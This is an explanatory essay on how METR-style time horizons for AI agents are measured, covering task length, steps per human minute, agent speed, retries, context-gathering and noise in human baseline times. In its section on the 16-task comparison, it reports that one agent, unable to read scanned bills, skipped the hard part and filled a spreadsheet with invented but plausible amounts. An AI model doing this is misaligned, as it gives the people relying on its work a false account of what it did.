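Some of these problems depend on what counts as one task. METR wants its tasks to be coherent units that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. By that rule, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Searching 10 million words for particular items isn't a long task either, since many people could search different parts at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) accordingly describes a time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" an agent can replace.

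The rule defines how to measure length, but the number of steps depends on what the client will accept. If each of the 1,000 answers is useful by itself, an error spoils only one answer, and errors don't compound. If the client needs all 1,000 to be right, every problem adds its own steps, and the chance of success shrinks as it would in a serial task.

METR's fitted curve for GPT-5 predicts 66% success on one-hour tasks and 26% on 8-hour tasks. If GPT-5 attempted eight independently chosen one-hour tasks, it would complete all eight only about 4% of the time. On this curve, a coherent 8-hour task is therefore much easier than eight unrelated one-hour tasks in a row. The 8-hour task may contain fewer than eight times as many steps as a one-hour task, or its steps may be less risky or easier to repair, but we can't tell which from the curve.

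The rule becomes harder to apply as tasks grow. Cotra argues that people can rarely split up an hour of debugging, and that the parts of a day-long project overlap. In her view, a month of software work divides fairly well, and several years' work nearly always should be divided. A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may be doing a single year-long task, but most very long software projects look more like bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, adding up one person's hours overstates the project's length in METR's sense.

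A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need. Across METR's tasks so far, which run up to perhaps 20 hours, that has been close to the time one person needs, but the two could soon differ. Splitting a project also takes time. Cotra guesses it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out.

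Team time would be a better guide to how much of the work has to happen in sequence, but a worse count of steps, because ten people working in parallel finish sooner without removing any of the places where an error could ruin the joint result. Dividing the work does make errors easier to repair. If someone can reliably check each of eight one-hour pieces, and GPT-5 gets up to three tries at each, its chance of finishing all eight rises from 4% to about 73%. This assumes that its failures are independent slips, and not all of them are.

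## What changes when agents work faster than people or take fewer actions?

An agent rarely spends two hours on a task that takes a person two hours. The time a person needs, the time the agent runs and the number of actions it takes are separate measures, and they can differ widely. An Anthropic report, quoted on the website Ftrain, compares METR's horizon of nearly 5 hours with turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Claude Code, 99.9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, partly because users interrupt Claude and Claude stops to ask questions.

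According to METR, agents are fast on the tasks they complete largely because they take fewer actions than people do. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they look fewer things up. Many also write code faster than people. METR doesn't publish running times because they vary greatly depending on which company hosts the model and how the agent is set up.

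METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) shows how much agent set-ups can differ. In ReAct, the simplest, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model plans a strategy, several copies propose actions and others rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the best-rated action. Both set-ups take one action at a time. Running time can also depend on trivial settings. *OSWorld 2.0* adds a 3-second pause after every action, so Claude Opus 4.7, which takes 318 actions per task, pauses for about 16 minutes per task.

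Horizons seem less sensitive to the set-up. METR compared its own set-ups, ReAct and Triframe, with the companies' coding products, Claude Code and Codex, by repeatedly resampling its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference is statistically significant.

### People and agents on the same 16 tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of how people and agents work. It covers 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's landing page. Three professionals attempted each task, using any software they liked. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. This produced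 48 recordings of people working and 64 of agents.

To compare the recordings, the researchers' software cut each one wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and labelled each resulting stage with a goal. A model then matched stages between pairs of recordings, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

People and agents shared 83.0% of these stages, and 99.8% of the matched stages came in the same order. An appendix gives a lower match of about 75% across all person-agent pairs, and 83.5% for pairs of people. The methods diverged at the next level of detail, where agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design. The agents' finer stages matched 34.9% of the stages of people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of the stages of people who didn't.

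On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. That makes them about 8.5 times as fast, with about 28 times fewer actions, so each agent action took roughly three times as long as a human one. On these averages, the agents' whole advantage in speed came from taking fewer actions, which supports METR's explanation. (The paper's introduction says that agents work "88.3–96.6% faster", but the upper figure is a reduction in actions.)

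Part of the gap in actions comes from how they are counted. The raw recordings of people averaged 5,831 actions, and merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls cut that to 981, compared with 34 for agents. A recorded human action might be typing a short phrase, while an agent can write an entire file in one action. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, the researchers also had to infer the actions from the agents' written explanations and could time them only to the minute.

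The agents' work was worse, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% below people's. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it skipped the hard part of the task and saved time by putting invented but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet. Comparing only tasks that both completed removes most such cases, but it also favours work that suits programs. People sometimes did more than the task required. Two of the three who designed the landing page also made versions for phones and tablets, which took them longer but added no point at which the required work could fail.

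### Slower on graphical interfaces

Agents lose their speed advantage when they have to click through an interface as a person does. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 small web tasks, each built around a single control such as a date picker. People took 4.8 seconds on average. Agents took between 3.7 and 21.5 times as long, depending on the model and which of four ways was used to present the page. They were slower even with the two presentations where their successful runs typically took as many actions as a person's. On a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 seconds per success, compared with 7 for people.

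Agents probably spend most of the extra time running the model before each action, which *OSWorld-Human* identified as the main source of delay in the agents it timed. Agents also lose time repeating failed attempts at difficult points, which partly explains why they took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts in *OSExpert* (2026), a test of professional computer skills.

Running time is a poor guide to the number of actions, even when comparing agents with each other. On the everyday online tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), the median person took 266 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 593 seconds and made 61 tool calls, while Qwen 3.5 took 621 seconds and made 37.

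Running slowly doesn't by itself make agents unreliable. Guan and colleagues found nine kinds of control, mostly sliders and draggable elements, that people operate in one or two actions but agents get right less than 60% of the time. Agents did worst at resizing a table column, succeeding 24.4% of the time. With sliders, they usually find the right control but can't set it to the right value. Agents' time horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, which METR similarly attributes to problems such as poor perception.

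### Faster running, fewer steps or fewer errors

Running time does not appear in the formula for an agent's half-life in human minutes:

half-life = ln 2 / (step density × per-step error)

An agent moved to chips that run twice as fast makes the same decisions in half the time, with the same risk of failure at each, so its half-life doesn't change. A different method can change the half-life because it can change the number of steps.

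Suppose an agent takes 2 steps for each minute a human would need, has a 0.5% chance of error at each step, and spends 15 seconds per step. The table shows the effects of different changes.

| Agent | Steps per human minute | Per-step error | Half-life | Running time on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5% | 69 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Faster chips | 2 | 0.5% | 69 minutes | 15 minutes |
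| Half as many steps | 1 | 0.5% | 138 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Half the error rate | 2 | 0.25% | 138 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Half as many steps, each twice as risky | 1 | 1% | 69 minutes | 15 minutes |

Halving the number of steps doubles the half-life, and so does halving the error rate. You can't tell which has happened from running time, since three agents in the table each take 15 minutes, but one has twice the half-life of the other two.

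An agent that takes fewer actions does not necessarily face fewer steps. If it writes a file in one action instead of ten, but the file still requires ten decisions that each carry a 0.5% risk of ruining the task, that one action has a 4.9% chance of ruining the task, and the half-life doesn't change. A method removes steps only if it removes chances to fail, as a script can when it replaces thousands of separate edits to a spreadsheet.

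Agents that work through programs can also face steps that people never do. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that agents often failed when converting their work from formats that suit programs, such as HTML, into the Word and PowerPoint files that people use. In an *OSWorld 2.0* task on purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's approval. Over the whole benchmark, with several calls allowed per turn, GPT-5.5 averaged 150 tool calls per task and Opus 4.7 averaged 597, yet they earned almost the same partial credit (49.5% and 48.9%).

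Agents skip some of the actions that catch mistakes. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* found that agents' recordings contain fewer corrections, requests for help and recoveries than people's. In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair made up less than 7% of every model's activity. Skipping a check shortens the run but makes an error more likely to go unrepaired, which raises the per-step error.

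### Comparing one agent with the next

A longer half-life in a newer agent therefore mixes two possible improvements, fewer steps and fewer errors. Two successive Claude models in *OSWorld 2.0* show how much the interpretation can depend on the choice of unit. These are their results with one tool call per turn:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13.9% | 18.5% |
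| Tool calls per task | 318 | 191 |
| Tokens written per task | 150,500 | 259,500 |

If every tool call were a step, the compounding formula would give Opus 4.7 an error rate of 0.62% per step and Opus 4.8 a rate of 0.88%, so the newer model would look less reliable. If each task instead has the same number of steps for every agent, the error rate per step fell by about 14% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

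These calculations are rough because they treat 108 very different tasks as if they had the same length, and because the newer model completed only about five more of them. Neither unit is obviously right. Opus 4.8 wrote nearly three times as many tokens per call as its predecessor, so each call may have involved more thought or more work.

Researchers can measure task length in human time without choosing what counts as a step. To tell whether an agent is taking fewer steps or making fewer errors, though, they would need to measure one of the two independently.

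### Time limits and token budgets

Speed affects success when runs have a time limit. *ClawBench* stops agents after 30 minutes. Sonnet 4.6 reached that limit without passing in 17.0% of its runs, and Qwen 3.5 in 5.2%. A faster model might have finished some of these tasks without being any more reliable at each step. Speed probably wouldn't have helped with others. In *ComponentBench*, 55.8% of failed runs ended with the agent repeating the same actions, usually because it couldn't operate an interface control.

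Token budgets can have the same effect. METR limits both tokens and time in its runs, and its staff check whether each model had enough tokens. In the comparison of set-ups, Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR raised the budget to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. GPT-5.5 also gained little from a higher turn limit in *OSWorld 2.0*, where it completed about 14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 turns.

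When agents do reach a limit on actions, it distorts the error rate inferred from their success rate. An agent that needs 600 actions for a task but is allowed only 500 will fail even if it never makes a mistake. Since longer tasks are more likely to exceed the limit, these failures look like errors that accumulate with task length.

Longer runs don't reliably produce better work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems from 15 scientific papers. Among submissions from the same agent, it found almost no correlation between quality and either running time or number of recorded steps. This doesn't show how extra time would have affected the result on any one problem, because agents may spend longest on the problems they find hardest.

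### Retries and checking

A fast agent can try again. If its attempts are independent and someone can recognise a success, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *p* is its chance on a single attempt. Suppose that the hazard rate is constant and the agent works eight times as fast as a person. On a task two half-lives long it succeeds 25% of the time, so in the time a person needs it can make eight attempts and has a 90% chance of at least one success. At four half-lives that falls to 40%, and at eight to 3%.

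An agent with half-life *h* needs an average of 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts to succeed at a task that takes a person time *t*. An agent eight times as fast as a person therefore loses its advantage in total time when the task is three half-lives long, because it then needs eight attempts on average. If the agent were sixteen times as fast, it would lose that advantage at four half-lives, only one later.

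The same calculation works for money. In the 16-task comparison, people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.94 with GPT-4o. One person's fee would therefore pay for about 10 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 or 26 with GPT-4o. If checking cost nothing, retries would cost as much as a person at a task length of 3.4 half-lives for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.7 for GPT-4o. Doubling the half-life doubles the affordable task length, while cheaper runs extend it slowly. That helps explain why *Agent Economics*, the forum post on agents' costs, treats the half-life as the only parameter that matters much.

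These figures are optimistic because failures are often not independent. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, and repeated attempts wouldn't help on the rest. If it has a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks, eight attempts at every task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 67%, compared with 99.6% if the attempts were independent.

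Someone also has to identify the successful attempt. METR's tasks mostly have automatic scoring, but much ordinary work doesn't. If an agent needs four attempts on average at a one-hour task, and a person takes 15 minutes to check each one, checking alone takes an hour, however fast the agent is. Among the professionals whom Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded, those who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used none, partly because they had to check and debug the results. They may also have been less skilled already. People who used AI for particular parts of a task worked 24.3% faster.

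METR has proposed a measure that includes more of these costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person cost the same for an equal improvement in a result. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The comparison covers human labour, computing power for experiments, and the cost of running the agent.

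Retrying helps little when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR estimates that some tasks of this kind are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. It also warns that doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over. Even if the agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complex, and each will take a person longer to sort out.

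## How should time spent gathering context be counted?

Much of the gap between the METR engineer's 5 minutes on the charting bug and the contractor's 81 came from what the engineer already knew. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge context, which they define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor familiar to most outside experts. A maintainer may remember similar bugs, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

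A task has at least two human completion times: a low-context time for a skilled newcomer and a high-context time for someone who knows the project. METR's time horizons use low-context time. METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't cover what an experienced employee does in a working day. A newcomer is a natural comparison for an agent because a model usually has general knowledge of the field from training but starts with no knowledge of the particular project.

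### METR's experiment on its own code

Kwa and colleagues tested which of the two times better predicts agents' success. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from a METR code repository that the models could not have seen in training. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it, which gave them six tasks. METR's maintainers completed all six tasks as part of their normal work. Outside baseliners attempted four of them, and agents running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all six, usually five times each. Maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1.

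| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's grade | o1's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the charting bug | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. On METR's main tasks, the o1 agent had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. Maintainers needed well under 39 minutes for each of the four tasks, so by their times the agent should have done most of them. Contractors took longer than 39 minutes on every task, which implies that the agent should have failed more often than not. Its average grade was 0.43, which fits the contractors' times better. The other two agents also did worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

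This evidence is thin because it comes from four tasks and three models from 2024, and one of the contractor times is for work that wasn't good enough to merge. The contractors and the agents also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out, for example, what the data-tracking program DVC was, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. Writing the comments was the simplest job for the maintainers, yet no agent completed it in about 30 runs. Low-context time may have predicted the agents' results partly by coincidence, because different gaps in knowledge happened to make the same tasks hard.

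Being new to a codebase seems to lengthen small tasks proportionally more than large ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, includes time estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. METR had baseliners attempt six of these tasks. Four had estimates of under 15 minutes, which METR had converted to 3.9 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two had estimates of 1 to 4 hours and took 2 to 3 hours, within that range. Six tasks are too few to settle much, but the results are consistent with people needing a roughly fixed amount of time to get to know a codebase, which would be most of the time spent on a small fix and little of the time spent on a large one.

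Leaving a fixed amount of context-gathering time out of each estimate would distort the growth of horizons as well as their level. With the SWE-bench time estimates, the horizon rises from 1.2 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4 to 51 minutes for o1, a factor of 43. On METR's own tasks, it rises from 8.6 to 39 minutes, a factor of less than 5. The task sets differ in other ways, but Kwa and colleagues think the short estimates for easy tasks explain part of the difference.

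### How much of programming is reading

METR designs its tasks to need little context, but its baseliners still spend time gathering it. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port.

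In ordinary programming the share is larger. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, logged 3,148 hours of work by 78 professional developers on seven projects. The developers spent about 58% of their time understanding programs, and senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median of 50% across 34 code changes, with wide variation between changes. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 58% to 70%.

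Time spent gathering context is hard to separate from time spent executing the task. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, points out that researchers have never agreed on what understanding code means, and that common ways of measuring it mostly don't correlate with each other. Reading and working also overlap. Wyrich describes evidence from the 1990s that people find bugs while they are still working out what a program does. An hour logged as understanding may therefore include the diagnosis that the repair depends on, and a wrong diagnosis makes the repair fail just as a wrong edit does.

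### Reading that costs an agent little

Human time overstates the number of steps when people spend it on something an agent does quickly and safely. For example, a model can read a long file in seconds and rarely needs to look up how to forward a port.

The time humans spend searching can differ greatly from the difficulty an agent faces, as one of METR's experiments shows. The task was to answer a question from a report stored somewhere in a set of nested folders. METR made a harder version by giving the folders random numbers for names, giving the files names like "final", and no longer naming the report in the question. Baseliners' time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for,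 it looked more widely. This was a single task with about a hundred runs, but the extra half-hour of human searching evidently didn't make the agent more likely to fail.

Giving agents context in advance also helps less than one might expect. Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the code and its conventions to coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with and without such files on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Context files in general raised the cost of a run by over 20%, because agents followed the instructions and explored and tested more.

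Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on success, over 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. However, a study this small would miss even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the near-misses Khatri examined, the agents had generally made engineering mistakes, such as choosing the wrong design, and nothing in the file would have prevented them. In one project, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, but was no more likely to succeed. This fits the idea that some context saves time without removing steps.

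But a context file contains only what somebody thought to write down, and much of it repeats what an agent can learn from the code. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite every task description as a detailed specification, because many of the original requests were too vague to test. Their agents therefore got some of the maintainers' unstated requirements whether or not they had the file.

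Agents also do not always read what they need to before acting. Of 32 failed o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, 16 ended because the agent gave up too early, often by answering before it had looked at all the necessary code or information. In one task, the instructions told agents where to find the documentation for a programming interface, but the agents typically guessed at the commands and read the documentation only after an error.

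### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Human time can also understate how hard a task is for an agent. An insider needs no time to recall what a client agreed to last week, and a newcomer can ask a colleague, but an agent may have no way to find out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses email as an example. Most emails take a person well under an hour to write, and models write quickly and well. But an agent asked to follow up on a conversation has no access to what the two people discussed, and one replying to a job offer has no information about whether its user wants the job.

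*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when such information is missing. It has a complete version of each of its 48 tasks and six versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules are vague or absent. The researchers ran 20 combinations of model and agent software, for 20,160 runs in all, and nobody answered the agents' questions. With an unclear goal, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. With unclear context, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens but were no more successful. With unclear rules, they finished almost as much of the work, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73 percentage points.

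Some of those failures were unavoidable, because the scoring included rules that nobody had told the agent. A real agent faces the same problem when its user forgets to mention a rule. Someone who already knew the rule would take the same time whether or not the task stated it, so high-context human time would not reflect how much harder the task is when the rule is left out.

These hidden steps can sometimes be counted. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators remove three to five critical pieces of information from each task, and the agent can recover each one by asking the right question. But agents often don't ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents on computer tasks, simulated users left out requirements mostly when they wanted information, and only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of those cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Asking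 also doesn't always help. When one agent asked which year a request referred to, all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and every attempt failed.

An agent can pass a project's tests without meeting the project's unwritten standards. In an experiment on real repository issues, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the model's changes by hand, and none was fit to merge as it stood.

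This obstacle may be temporary. Samuel Albanie argued in a forum comment on METR's paper that agents take in information far faster than people do but don't get the chat threads, emails, plans and meeting transcripts from which employees learn. Albanie called this a "context overhang" and predicted that horizons would rise sharply once agents had access. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) is less optimistic. It treats the ability to work within an organisation as separate from technical skill, because such work also involves questions of authority, conflicting interests and changing commitments. More documents would help with some of that, but an agent can't settle from a transcript which of two managers has the final say. The studies of context files don't show which view is right, because the files contained little of the information Albanie had in mind.

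### Two tasks of 120 minutes

Suppose two tasks each take a newcomer 120 minutes. The first involves 90 minutes of reading and 30 of execution, and the second involves 10 of reading and 110 of execution. If an agent takes one step for each minute the newcomer spends on execution, but only one for every ten minutes spent reading, the first task has 39 steps and the second has 111.

| | Mostly reading | Mostly execution |
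|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's time | 120 min | 120 min |
| Insider's time, with no reading needed | 30 min | 110 min |
| Steps for the agent | 39 | 111 |
| Success with 1% error at every step | 68% | 33% |
| Success with 10% error at reading steps, 1% at others | 29% | 30% |
| Success with 1% error, plus one unwritten fact the agent guesses half the time | 34% | 16% |

When every step carries a 1% risk of a fatal error, the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty for the agent, although the newcomer's time is the same for both. The insider's time at least ranks them correctly. When reading steps carry a 10% risk, the newcomer's time predicts success better than the insider's, even though one task still has almost three times as many steps, because ten minutes of reading then carry about the same risk as ten minutes of execution (10% compared with 9.6%). Human time can therefore predict success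 well without being a good count of steps, as long as the risk per minute is similar.

The example suggests one way to interpret METR's experiment. If the agents had rarely failed at finding their way around the code, the maintainers' times should have predicted the agents' success fairly well. They didn't, so finding context was probably a source of failure for those 2024 models. An agent that reads more reliably would have success rates closer to the 68% and 33% in the table, and the insider's time would predict its results better. Recording both times for each task would let researchers check for this shift. Neither time would account for the unwritten fact, which halves the agent's chances on both tasks but takes the insider no time.

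Context time also can't simply be added across tasks. Ten contractors who each spent 81 minutes repairing a bug like the charting bug would take 13.5 hours in total. A single contractor who learned the code on the first repair and then matched the maintainer's 5 minutes would need about 2 hours for all ten. Estimates for long projects therefore depend on whether one person retains the knowledge from task to task. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone for agents partly because new hires are often finishing their onboarding by then, so an agent that could handle month-long tasks might be able to acquire context as an employee does.

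### MirrorCode

If agents fail at long tasks because they lack context, they should be able to do much longer tasks when they have all the context they need. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, comes close to testing this. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times. Epoch AI describes these materials as a precise specification. The new program must match the original's output exactly on every test, including some that the agent never sees.

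Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours and for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 working hours). The previous model, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. An agent with a constant hazard rate and a 12-hour half-life would finish an 80-hour task about 1% of the time.

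The result fits the idea that execution is much less risky for agents when they don't have to guess what is wanted. But there are other possible explanations. An agent can score its work against the visible tests at any time, so it can find and fix errors that would go unnoticed in ordinary work. Models have also probably seen these open-source programs in training. When Epoch AI checked for memorisation, it found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did seem to remember, but it can't rule out that memory helped. The human time is also an estimate, and the task could be anywhere from 7 to nearly 60 times as long as Opus 4.6's horizon.

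Gotree also counted as a failure under the benchmark's rule, because even the best versions missed one of the 2,001 tests, an unusual case involving dates. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. So even with a complete specification, agents still fail when a program takes enough work to build.

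## How well does human time predict whether an agent succeeds?

The main evidence that human time measures difficulty for agents comes from METR's original paper. For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the models they tested and compared that average with the logarithm of the task's human time. Average success fell by about 7 percentage points each time human time doubled. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks (an R² of 0.83).

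Much of that fit depends on the 66 very short tasks, such as picking a file name, which most of the models nearly always passed. In the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) questioned whether the relationship holds for longer tasks. When a commenter removed the very short tasks, R² fell to 0.51, although the slope barely changed.

A METR researcher replied that R² falls when the range of human times shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, human time couldn't explain any of the differences in success between them, and R² would be zero. This is right, but it also means that the 0.83 applies only across the whole range, from seconds to many hours. Human time is a much weaker guide for comparing a one-hour task with a four-hour one.

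*BRIDGE* (2026) supports METR's approach with data from several benchmarks. It estimated each task's difficulty from models' results alone and found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's fitted curve also assumes a straight line, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a jump in difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite. In their main model,

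log-odds of success = ability − *β* × difficulty

Each system has its own ability and each task has its own difficulty, but *β* is the same for all systems and tasks. A task's difficulty is the sum of the average difficulty for its human time, an adjustment for its family of similar tasks, and a remainder specific to that task. The average follows a flexible curve that never falls as human time rises.

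The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, 30-minute tasks in METR's suite were hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It scored better than a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two versions give nearly the same success curves.

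The flat stretch conflicts with the assumption that steps are proportional to human time and all carry the same risk of failure. Under that assumption, a 30-minute task would have 15 times as many steps as a 2-minute task, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks (0.9 to the fifteenth power). The flat curve implies that it would still succeed on nearly 90%. Either the longer tasks in this range have few extra steps, or their steps are much less risky. Difficulty rises again above 30 minutes, so a single number of steps per minute and a single error rate per step can't describe the whole suite.

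The way METR timed people may be partly responsible, because baseliners spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions. If the share of reading varies from task to task, some 15-minute tasks may involve little more real work than some 5-minute ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could bend again for tasks longer than METR's current maximum of about 30 hours. The existing line may not predict how much harder a 300-hour task is than a 30-hour one.

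### Tasks of the same length

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5, for example, got the same result on all six runs for about two-thirds of tasks near its horizon. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, this would happen on only about 3% of tasks. Across all 26 systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated runs at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, while the straight-line model, which treats runs as independent, predicts about 60%.

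Different models also tend to struggle with the same tasks, and task length only partly explains this. The average correlation between two models' success rates was about 0.7. Kwa and colleagues then compared each model's success with what a task's length predicted, and the differences still had a correlation of 0.38. Something not reflected in human time must therefore make some tasks harder for many models.

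One such reason is what METR calls messiness. METR's staff checked its longer tasks for 16 features common in real work, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, or no way to check an answer. Each feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points below what the task's length predicted. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while METR thinks writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. The staff chose features they expected to be difficult for models, so the effect may be smaller for later models.

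*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a forum analysis, used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on a range of properties. It concludes that simple, objectively measurable properties do not easily describe what agents are currently best at.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, showed how this hidden variation in difficulty affects reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, but half of one-hour tasks are easier, with ten times the odds, and half are harder, with a tenth of the odds. Its chances are then 91% on the easier tasks and 9% on the harder ones, which still average 50%. If its chance on a typical task is 80%, the same variation gives 98% and 29%, which average only 63%. At high success rates, the harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones can raise it.

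An 80% horizon for typical tasks can therefore be much longer than one for tasks picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 48 seconds for random ones. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which Moss thought applied to typical tasks and was therefore far too high for random ones.

METR's researchers disagreed in the comments. They pointed out that METR fits its curve to all tasks, hard and easy, so the curve already reflects much of the variation. Moss accepted that METR's figure did not describe typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model to estimate 80% horizons, the length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time. For recent agents, these were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model was treating errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The two analyses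 used much the same data, but their 80% horizons for recent agents differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Noise in the human times

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by the statistician Alexander Barry, estimates how large those errors are by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with measured times. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true human time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

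A task that one baseliner finished in an hour might therefore really be a 20-minute task or a 3-hour one. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow the error to a factor of about 1.6. If an expert estimates 8 hours, the true time could be between 2 and 32 hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

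These errors tend to make the strongest agents' 50% horizons too long, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be too high. To estimate this effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry considers the method very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Noise tends to make 80% horizons too short.

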